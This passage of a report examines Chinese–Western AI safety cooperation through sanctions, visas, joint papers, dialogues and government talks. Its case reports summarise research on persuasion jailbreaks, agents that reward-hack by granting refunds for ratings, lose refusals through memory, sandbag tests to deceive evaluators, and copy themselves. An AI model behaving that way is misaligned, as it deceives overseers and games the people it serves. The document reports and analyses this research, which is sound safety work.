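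The question of whether reviewing a paper is a service predates the NeurIPS dispute. OFAC once required American journals to get permission before editing papers by authors in embargoed countries. It reversed that ruling in 2004, which let IEEE continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Substantial rewriting could still be prohibited, according to Caixin's digest.

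NeurIPS now states that providing peer review to an SDN is "strictly prohibited". The 2004 decision, which looks more lenient, concerned authors in embargoed countries, not organisations that the Treasury has blocked by name. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. A general answer from OFAC would also help other conferences, which otherwise each have to rely on their own lawyers.

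### Safety workshops

AI safety researchers often present early results at workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single topic attached to the main conference. The few dozen people who work on the same problem are easier to find there than in a hall of 5,000 posters. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026, up from 63 workshops the year before (NeurIPS, 2026). Each workshop may have at most eight organisers, and nobody may be listed on more than two proposals.

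Nobody seems to have published a count of the Chinese-affiliated organisers, speakers and papers at the safety workshops, so it is unknown whether their share matches the 41% of NeurIPS authors who work in China. The share may be lower among speakers and organisers, because workshop organisers recruit one another and invite speakers they have heard of, whereas the main conference's reviewers don't see authors' names. If the leading Western and Chinese safety researchers rarely meet, their workshops will tend to include few people from the other group.

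Counting the organisers of even a few workshops would be informative. If organisers were a random sample of NeurIPS authors, a team of eight would have about three from China, and the chance of having none would be 0.59⁸, or about 1.5%. Organisers are often colleagues or friends, so one all-Western team wouldn't prove much, but several would be hard to explain by chance. Papers would need a separate count because anyone can submit one, so a workshop with few Chinese organisers could still attract many Chinese authors.

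In the main programme in Sydney, Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan will give the invited talk on alignment, while Liu will speak about how AI systems can learn from industrial work. This is only a hint, and it could easily be a coincidence, since there are just 13 invited speakers across the whole conference.

### Visas and the choice of host country

Researchers whose papers are accepted may still be unable to enter the host country. At IJCAI in Bremen, China had the most registrations, with 669 people or 26% of the total, just two more than Germany. But a reporter for 雷峰网 saw far fewer Chinese participants. An Bo, a deputy chair of the programme committee, said strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou were a large part of the reason.

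The registration figure is a bad measure of attendance because conferences normally require at least one author of each accepted paper to register, even if that person doesn't travel. The 669 registrations amount to only about 1.2 for each of the 541 Chinese papers IJCAI accepted. An's account is credible because An worked with the organisers, but no one has published the number of refusals. It is also unclear how many people stayed away because of cost or their employers' travel rules. Germany's case shows that visa trouble occurs outside the United States too.

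American visa refusals for conference trips are just as poorly documented. Proclamation 10043 applies to student and exchange visas, so it doesn't formally block someone who comes for a week on a business visa, though they can still be refused or wait a long time. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because applying for an American visa takes so long.

Of the 14 in-person NeurIPS meetings from 2010 to 2025, six had their main site in the United States, six in Canada and two in Spain. In 2025 the organisers added a second site in Mexico City, partly because of visa problems, but 463 people attended there, fewer than 2% of in-person attendees. For 2026 they moved the main meeting to Sydney, with smaller sites in Paris and Atlanta. They had chosen Sydney before the sanctions dispute.

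Moving the conference out of the United States would solve only some of its problems, though Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter after the dispute that leaving seemed "the natural solution to a lot of problems". Chinese citizens also need a visa for Australia and France, so moving the meeting changes which consulate decides. A meeting in Sydney is still subject to American sanctions, because the foundation that reviews and publishes the papers is American. The foundation itself would have to move to escape them, as some of its critics proposed in March.

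Holding NeurIPS abroad can also hurt Chinese-born researchers in the United States. A Chinese doctoral student at Berkeley whose visa has expired may stay and finish the degree, but would need a new visa to return from Sydney. The Atlanta site lets this student present without leaving the country. A former classmate from Peking University may find Sydney easier to reach than Atlanta, so the two could both attend NeurIPS without meeting.

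An told Leiphone (雷峰网) that IJCAI's organisers were considering changes to the programme for their 2027 meeting in Kyoto that would help more Chinese researchers take part, but had not yet decided what the changes would be.

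## Case reports: joint technical safety research

The NeurIPS dispute caused difficulties for mixed Chinese and Western teams. Conference statistics don't show what such teams do together, so this section covers six papers from 2023 to 2026, four of them from 2025 or 2026. Each has authors at a mainland Chinese and a Western institution. The papers were chosen for variety and consist of two experiments, three surveys and a policy paper. None proposes a new training method as its main result.

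Six papers chosen this way can't show how common joint work is or what share of it consists of surveys. Well-known papers are also easier to find, and teams that fell out, lost their funding or quit because of legal advice usually published nothing.

### Two experiments

Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech and Hongpeng Lin of Renmin University in Beijing shared first place on *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). Their four co-authors all worked at American universities. Many earlier jailbreaks relied on strange strings of characters or elaborate role-play. This team tested whether ordinary persuasion, of the kind that psychologists and marketing researchers study, would also get a model to ignore its safety rules. It did so more than 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 2, when the attacker had ten tries. (If the tries are independent, a success rate of about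 22% on each is enough to reach 92% over ten.)

American sources paid for most of this work. The acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, two Pentagon funders (DARPA and the Office of Naval Research), a programme that Amazon runs with Virginia Tech, and free research credits from OpenAI, whose models the team was attacking. They list no Chinese funder. The House committees were looking for this combination when they counted Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors, but in this paper the team warned American companies about a weakness in their own products.

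The acknowledgements also show contacts outside the author list. The team thanked Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, and a group of Princeton researchers, including Boyi Wei, for discussion or feedback. A year and a half later, Wei was the only Western-affiliated author of a paper on an experiment led from Shanghai.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025), which describes that experiment, has 11 authors. The two lead authors, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, did the work as interns at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory supported the project, and China's National Natural Science Foundation partly funded the Jiao Tong team. The paper doesn't describe Wei's contribution. Wei had studied how attackers could use self-improving agents, and that work may have led to the collaboration.

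Shao and colleagues examined AI agents that change themselves as they work. An agent can retrain its underlying model, build up a memory of past tasks, make or download new tools, or reorganise the steps it follows. The researchers wanted to know whether these changes would make an agent less safe even if nobody was trying to corrupt it.

For the memory test, they had an agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. They then gave it those notes while it handled requests for harmful code. The notes came from harmless programming tasks, but the agent refused far fewer of the harmful requests than before. A change of workflow had a similar effect. The team also tried simple remedies, mostly extra instructions, with mixed success:

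| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | After the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Downloaded tools | Malicious software rejected | No earlier stage | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The last row gives the results for Qwen3-235B, the best of six models at spotting malicious code that the researchers had hidden in popular software projects. The loss of safety caused by retraining was harder to repair. Every model that trained on data it had generated itself became less safe, and an extra round of safety training raised one model's score on a standard test only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

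In a simulated customer-service job, an agent granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A developer who tested the agent after 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

The introduction says that agents made and reused unsafe tools in "over 76%" of cases, but that was the result for the worst of eight models, and the average was 65.5%. Each model faced only 25 such tasks, so the worst model and the best (56%) differed by just five tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge. It may have scored its own results too leniently, although it was rated the most easily misled in the memory tests, where a human also checked the answers.

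The team combined test sets from both countries. HarmBench and RedCode come largely from American researchers (Dawn Song co-wrote RedCode), and SALAD-Bench is Chinese. The two research communities already share many of their benchmarks by publishing them.

The 2026 grant bans would bar an American in Wei's position from using a Pentagon grant for this work, because Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are both on the Pentagon's list. The paper's acknowledgements list no American funder, so the bans would not have stopped it directly.

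### Surveys by large teams

Researchers from rival countries can write a survey together with little legal risk, because it summarises other people's research that is already public. Each author can draft a chapter at home.

*AI Alignment* (2023) was an early example. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University led it, with co-authors at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang had already written a paper on machine learning for games with one co-author, Stephen McAleer of Carnegie Mellon.

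The survey groups the goals of alignment under four principles: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also separates "forward" alignment (training a system to behave well) from "backward" alignment (gathering evidence about whether it does and governing the system accordingly). The team wrote the survey for beginners and promised to keep updating it.

Tianyi Qiu in Beijing and Zhonghao He in Cambridge, who both worked on the survey, later did original research together. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines whether chatbots that learn from people, who in turn learn from chatbots, could entrench false beliefs across a population. A mathematical model and simulations showed how this could happen. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the range of concepts narrowed around the release of some new model versions, which the paper describes as only partial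 support. Working on a survey together can evidently lead to further joint research, though one example doesn't show that it often does.

Yang's group led a second survey, *AI Deception* (2025), with a much longer list of participants. It names 11 senior advisers, a core team based mostly at Peking University, and 41 "contributors and technical advisors". Nine of the 41 have a Western affiliation, among them Oxford, Stanford, Johns Hopkins, ETH Zürich and Microsoft Research. One is Alex Qiu, listed under both Peking University and Anthropic, which doesn't mean that Anthropic took part as a company. The advisers include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and two Oxford professors, Philip Torr and Robert Trager. (Zeng Yi appears as "Yi Zeng", exactly like the Virginia Tech researcher who co-led the persuasion experiment, so an automated count could easily merge the two.)

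*AI Deception* defines deception by its effects. A system deceives someone if three conditions hold:

1. It sends a signal that leads the person to act in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the system.
2. The action is reasonable given what the person now believes.
3. That belief differs from the system's own.

Suppose a model fails a test of hacking skills that it could have passed, and the tester therefore approves it for release. This is deception if release serves the model's objectives, whether or not the model "intended" to deceive. A mistake about a historical date is not deception, because it does not serve those objectives.

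The definition avoids the dispute over whether a machine can have intentions, but it still requires researchers to establish what the machine believes, which may be no easier. The survey also goes beyond its evidence in places. It describes deception as impossible to remove without damaging a model's intelligence, although it includes a chapter on ways to reduce it. The studies it reviews show that models sometimes deceive people, but they can't rule out a future training method that would stop this.

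*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) surveys the kind of agent that Shao's team had tested a year earlier. About half of its 31 authors are at Zhejiang University, and only one, Zehao Jin of Georgia Tech, is at a Western university. The last author, Shouling Ji of Zhejiang, has a doctorate from Georgia Tech, which may explain the collaboration. In a count like ETO's, this paper would be one American–Chinese collaboration, and so would the persuasion paper, although five of that paper's six authors worked in America.

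The paper by Chen and colleagues also has an author from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military and has been on the Entity List since 2015. An American researcher who joins a large team can thus end up with a military co-author, perhaps without ever speaking to that person.

### A workshop that produced a paper

The Safe AI Forum, the Western non-profit that convenes IDAIS, brought 20 people together for a two-day workshop on AI systems that do AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) presents the results. Seven of its 13 authors were at Western organisations, including Redwood Research, FAR AI and Mila, and six were at Chinese ones: Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Tsinghua and Concordia AI. Joshua Clymer of Redwood and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum were the core contributors.

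Scientists at an IDAIS meeting in 2024 had called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. To make this rule more concrete, the workshop participants agreed on two thresholds and on what developers should do before reaching each.

A company reaches the first threshold when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by dismissing half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, even if agents do most of the work, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power.

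Agents cross the second threshold when they can quickly improve AI systems to a catastrophic level, for example within a year, with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before that point, companies should promptly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks they discover, and protect their software against theft by well-resourced attackers and by the AI systems themselves.

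These recommendations suit a group from rival countries. A company would report to its own government, so neither side has to reveal anything to the other. Better protection against theft helps both, though the attackers that people in each country worry about most include the other's intelligence services. But the recommendations are not binding, and Clymer and colleagues ran no experiments. The organisers also chose the participants, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what Chinese and Western researchers generally think.

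### Comparing the teams

| Paper | Kind of work | Led from | Probable origin of the tie | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Alignment* | Survey | Peking University | Earlier co-authors | None |
| *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* | Attack on safeguards | American universities | Unclear | Public American models |
| Clymer and colleagues | Policy paper | Redwood Research, Safe AI Forum | Organised workshop | None |
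| Shao and colleagues | Experiment on agents | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Perhaps a shared topic | Public Chinese and American models |
| *AI Deception* | Survey | Peking University | Earlier co-authors and advisers | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Survey | Zhejiang University | Perhaps a former university | None |

Personal history probably explains three of the six ties, though the evidence is fairly direct only for Yang's two surveys. The same pattern appears in *Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey of attacks on large models and defences against them, led from Fudan University. Its first author, Xingjun Ma, has a doctorate from the University of Melbourne, and a former supervisor there, James Bailey, is a co-author. If such links are typical, a fall in the number of Chinese students abroad could eventually reduce joint work.

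Several of the same people also worked on more than one of these papers. Isabella Duan and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, Yawen Duan of Concordia AI and Min Yang of Fudan took part in both the workshop paper and the deception survey. Siddiqui also co-wrote Bucknall's study of where rivals could cooperate. The six papers therefore represent fewer than six independent collaborations, and a funding cut or travel ban that affected two small organisations could interrupt several projects at once.

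Only two of the six teams ran experiments, and both used released models that any customer or downloader could test. Neither team needed enormous amounts of computing. The largest open model that Shao's team used, Qwen3-Coder, has 480 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 960 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 12 Nvidia H100 chips. The American rule on remote computing starts at about 760 H100s.

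### Joint testing between institutions

No Chinese institution is publicly known to have tested a frontier model with a Western one. Companies or government institutes that tested a model together would learn more about each other's methods than most co-authors do.

Western governments run joint tests of AI models with partners other than China. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, but China did not. A report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and called for a system centred on the United Nations, with shared testing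 tools and platforms.

China's nearest equivalent is mostly domestic. Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and tested models in seven risk areas. Both organisations are Chinese, so this is not a tie in the sense used here, though AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the tests build on global best practices. The laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), mentions plans to work with external partners but doesn't name a Western one.

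Joint testing is hard to arrange even between American companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents this exercise as a basis for closer cooperation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that in 2026 the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models but didn't reach a deal. Those companies are in the same city and under the same laws, whereas a Chinese and an American developer would also have to deal with export controls, fear of theft and, in Anthropic's case, a policy of not serving Chinese-owned companies.

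American and Chinese organisations have agreed on methods and vocabulary. Companies from both countries worked on security standards for AI through the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based group founded in 2023. The standards cover risks such as data leaks and tampering with models, and GZERO Media called the collaboration rare. In August 2024, American and Chinese experts published a glossary that gives each side's definitions of AI terms in national security. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that they updated it in January 2026, and describes it as a modest contribution of the kind that survives political disruption because it is useful to both sides at home.

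Neither product required anyone to open a model to outsiders, nor does the incident channel that the two governments planned in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the channel would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. Shared tests could make warnings sent through it more useful, since a government that receives one will want to know how the other side measured the danger.

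### What open-weight models make possible

Open-weight models let researchers check each other's findings without agreeing to work together. In early 2025, a division of the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful prompts, and it failed to block any of them. A Chinese team soon followed with *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which cited the American results, noted that most tests so far had been in English, and evaluated R1 and another DeepSeek model with a Chinese-language test set. Together the two teams learned more about R1 than either did alone, though their work would not appear in a count of joint papers.

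Researchers can also do more with open weights than with a model they can only reach online. Shao's team could study self-training only in open models, because it needed the weights from before and after the training. With GPT-5 and Claude, the team could vary only the model's inputs, such as its memory. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese researchers can't rely on being able to repeat even those experiments. They can rerun the tests on Llama or Qwen at any time.

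Entity List restrictions matter less here too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated set of safety tests for agents, found that GLM-5.1 was harder to lead into unsafe behaviour than several closed models and second only to Anthropic's Claude family. GLM-5.1 comes from Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, but an American laboratory can download the model and check this result without a licence.

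Chinese open models are now common enough to serve as shared research material. They accounted for 41% of downloads over one year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Qwen, according to Just Security. These figures cover all uses, of which safety research is probably a tiny part.

Open weights can't replace cooperation before a release. Once outsiders can download a model, criminals can too, and the developer can't recall the copies. The weights also come without the training data and usually without the filters that a company puts around its own service, so tests of the bare model may not match what customers experience. Researchers learn nothing from open weights about the closed or unreleased models for which an early warning would matter most.

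China's new export controls may also make access to Chinese weights less certain. The October 2026 draft lists 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through programming interfaces. Days later, an account affiliated with state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This supports the view of Concordia AI's writers that the controls won't end open releases.

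The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models. If the strictest tier covered the most capable models, safety researchers abroad would lose access to the weights they most want to study. The exemption for programming interfaces would still let them send prompts to a restricted model, but not retrain it or examine its internals.

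## Records of dialogues and jointly written reports

Chinese and Western scientists rarely test models together, but they have repeatedly agreed in writing on what governments and companies should do about AI risk. The documents show what the signatories were willing to say in public, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone acted on them.

### The IDAIS meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Three more meetings had followed by July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

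| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety to home authorities, money for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before release, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |

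The Oxford requests were mostly rules that any government could adopt alone. In Beijing, the scientists turned to outcomes that everyone should prevent, and drew red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or deceive their creators. The red line on deception is the hardest to check, because a model that can mislead its testers also makes their results on the other four unreliable.

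*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes three days of work in Venice on ways to stop anyone from breaching the Beijing red lines. Turing Award winners Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton took part with governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. The participants wanted developers to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

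By the time of the Shanghai meeting, researchers had found in experiments that models sometimes deceived their testers, so the Beijing red line on deception had become a practical problem. At the meeting, Hinton, Yao and their colleagues concentrated on misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The series continued in 2026, when Chinese and Western scientists signed another declaration in London.

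Over the first four meetings, the requests became more precise about who should do what and easier for rival governments to accept. Registering every powerful model, including copies of open ones, would have been a large new burden in both countries, whereas a developer that reports to its own government reveals nothing to the other side.

### The *Science* paper and the International AI Safety Report

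The 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks had 25 authors, including Dawn Song, Bengio and three Tsinghua professors. A fourth mainland author, Gao Qiqi, worked at a university of politics and law in Shanghai. According to the paper, only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. It calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and recommends rules that tighten automatically when models gain certain abilities.

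The Oxford signatories asked for the same one-third share in 2023, about a week after the *Science* paper first appeared online. Several people signed both texts, so the two are not independent evidence of Chinese–Western agreement.

The International AI Safety Report involves many more people. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it, Bengio chairs it, and the UK AI Security Institute has provided its secretariat. The second edition came out in February 2026. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

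Chinese experts can contribute to the report in two ways. Each participating government, including China's, nominates one person to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. China nominated Zeng Yi for the first full edition, in January 2025. Bengio's team also recruits people for their expertise. For that edition, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers. It is hard to say how much the Chinese contributors changed the text, because a list of names doesn't show who shaped which passage.

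For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a panel member. But the independent experts had full discretion over the content, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments can't veto sentences in the report, whereas they approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Nominating a panel member therefore doesn't mean that a government endorses the findings.

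Some descriptions of the report's backing blur this difference. The blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026) lists China among the report's backers and accuses the United States of refusing to join them. The official release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), attributes the backing to the panel, whose nominees come from more than 30 countries and organisations. The first edition had nominees from 30 countries, one more than the second. That is consistent with an American withdrawal, although other countries could also have joined or left. American scientists still contributed to the second edition.

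### Who convenes the meetings and who pays

The Safe AI Forum organises IDAIS. At the time of the Venice meeting, it was a project of FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit whose donors have included Open Philanthropy. The partner for that meeting was the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, and the scientists met in the institute's palace in Venice.

In practice, meetings in China need a Chinese host, partly because of the 2017 law on foreign non-profits. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted a meeting in March 2024, a year before the United States put it on the Entity List.

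Concordia AI, which works from the Chinese side, calls itself a social enterprise and says that no government funds it. Besides tracking and testing, it organizes events abroad. *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop*, a summary by aisafetychina in Concordia's newsletter, describes one of them.

Much of the Western funding comes from philanthropists who already worry about catastrophic AI risk, while the Chinese hosts are mostly state-backed. The organisers have little reason to invite people who think the danger is imaginary. Agreement at the dialogues is therefore weaker evidence of opinion in either country than readers might assume from the signatories' fame.

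The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) holds some meetings of its own, but it mainly represents its member institutions abroad. Those institutions answer to their own superiors, so if CnAISDA promised a British official a joint test, one of the institutions would have to agree to run it.

### Track 2 dialogues

In a Track 2 dialogue, people who hold no government office discuss matters that their governments handle. The best-known one on AI is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates their collaboration to October 2019, so the series has continued through a pandemic, the breakdown of official AI talks and three American presidential terms.

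More than 30 people attended the 13th round, in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025. The speakers included CISS's director, Da Wei, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. Participants worked through scenarios to decide how serious different AI risks are and what to do about each, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). They also compared what each side means by "loss of control". A warning about loss of control is of little use if the government receiving it understands the term differently. The glossary of AI terms that American and Chinese experts published in 2024 came out of the same dialogue series.

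The talks are mainly about security policy, and technical safety researchers are not the core of the group. Americans with Pentagon grants may also hesitate to take part, because CISS is on the Pentagon's list of risky research institutions.

Companies have held separate talks. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, some from Tsinghua, in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings. Nobody announced them at the time, so a count based on published statements will miss some contacts.

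Two other dialogues had AI on their agendas along with other subjects, but neither was a meeting of safety researchers. American and Chinese former officials, scholars and business people held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), an American non-profit and a Chinese investment fund convened it, and the agenda included semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. In August 2026 Beijing hosted a Track 1.5 dialogue, a format that includes officials, with the Asia Society on the American side. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the delegates planned to discuss working together on AI, as well as trade and political trust.

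### The government channel

Official talks have been much less regular than the unofficial ones:

- **November 2023:** Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to start government talks on AI, the point from which Fudan University traces the channel.
- **May 2024:** Officials met in Geneva for a day. They issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not resume before Biden left office, and they stayed dormant through 2025.
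- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue, which China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Negotiators held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue, with a further round in November, and on a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.
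- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Shenzhen.

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side of the new dialogue, which grew out of trade negotiations. The link to trade may make the dialogue easier to arrange, because the two trade teams already meet often, but it may also put the dialogue at risk if the tariff truce fails.

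#### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public sign that the U.S.-China AI dialogue planned for November took place, at least as a separate meeting of officials. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Xinhua's account of the summit, which Xiong (2026) edited for republication as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions no session on AI. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a Caixin photo caption still described the next dialogue as set for November.

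The White House promised an exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither specified who would attend, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If they don't, the dialogue missed its first deadline.

The results of the summit are also uncertain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits, but Xinhua's account mentions nothing that specific. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions comes from an interview with Bessent, who also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit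 in Miami.

#### Do scientists have a role?

Researchers have no public, formal role in the U.S.-China government talks on AI. Neither government's September announcement mentions researchers, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation or CnAISDA. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, as of mid-November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

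The agenda would be hard to manage without researchers. A source cited in Quartz (2026) said China wanted technical talks, not political ones. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on the November agenda, the commentary account 玉渊谭天, which is linked to Chinese state television, expected the two sides to start with basic questions, such as which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a government that fails to report one. Treasury and commerce officials can negotiate a reporting deadline, but they need someone who tests models to tell them what a serious loss of control looks like.

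### From statement to result: the Venice call for verification research

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, credits unofficial dialogues, including the first two IDAIS meetings, with informing later official negotiations. The Venice meeting allows a test of this claim because its signatories made a specific request.

The signatories wanted research on verification, meaning ways for an outsider to confirm a developer's safety claims without learning its trade secrets. An inspector might want to know, for instance, whether a company ran the safety tests it reported, and on the same model it released. Audits, tamper-proof software records or devices built into chips could help. The signatories also called for global funds, financed by states, companies and philanthropists, for this and other safety research. They wanted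 the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research.

Nobody appears to have set up a fund close to that scale. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) as both "proposed" and "enacted" on 8 September 2024, but that is only the day the scientists issued it. When they met in Shanghai ten months later, they were still asking for red lines that outsiders could verify.

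The call may have had more effect on research. In their 2025 study, Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and colleagues identified verification as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. The same year, an Oxford-led team that included Robert Trager published a long study of how to verify international AI agreements. But Western researchers were working on verification before Venice. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed checking compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring chips. The call may have drawn more people to this research, but there is no sign that it led to a joint Chinese–Western experiment.

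The Beijing red lines have a clearer record. At a workshop that the Safe AI Forum itself organised, Clymer and colleagues turned the red line on self-improvement into two thresholds for companies. In December 2024 a Fudan University team published an experiment on self-copying, with "red line" in its title. An open-weight model from Meta made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. The team had given the models tools and told them to copy themselves, so the result shows that they were able to do it but not that they were inclined to. Many researchers worried about self-copying before the Beijing meeting, so the Fudan team might have run the experiment without the red lines.

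The dialogues' effects on policy can only be judged by comparing dates and topics. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting and contingency plans, and two years later the American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel. In Dubai, the Brookings–Tsinghua group discussed risk tiers and loss of control, and ten months later both topics were on the expected agenda for November. The Dubai case is stronger because the wording is close and the interval is short. But the article that described the agenda drew partly on interviews with core participants in Track 2 talks, so it may reflect their hopes as much as officials' plans. Hotlines between rival powers also long predate IDAIS, so the idea for the incident channel may have come from elsewhere.

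### Cheap signatures and familiar names

Sceptics can point out that signing a statement requires almost nothing of a professor. Nobody who signed in Venice had to pay into a fund, hand over a test set or open a laboratory to inspectors. The statements are addressed mainly to governments and companies, which didn't sign them and can ignore them. General wording can also hide disagreement. An American and a Chinese scientist may both support "red lines" while each expects the other country's developers to cross them.

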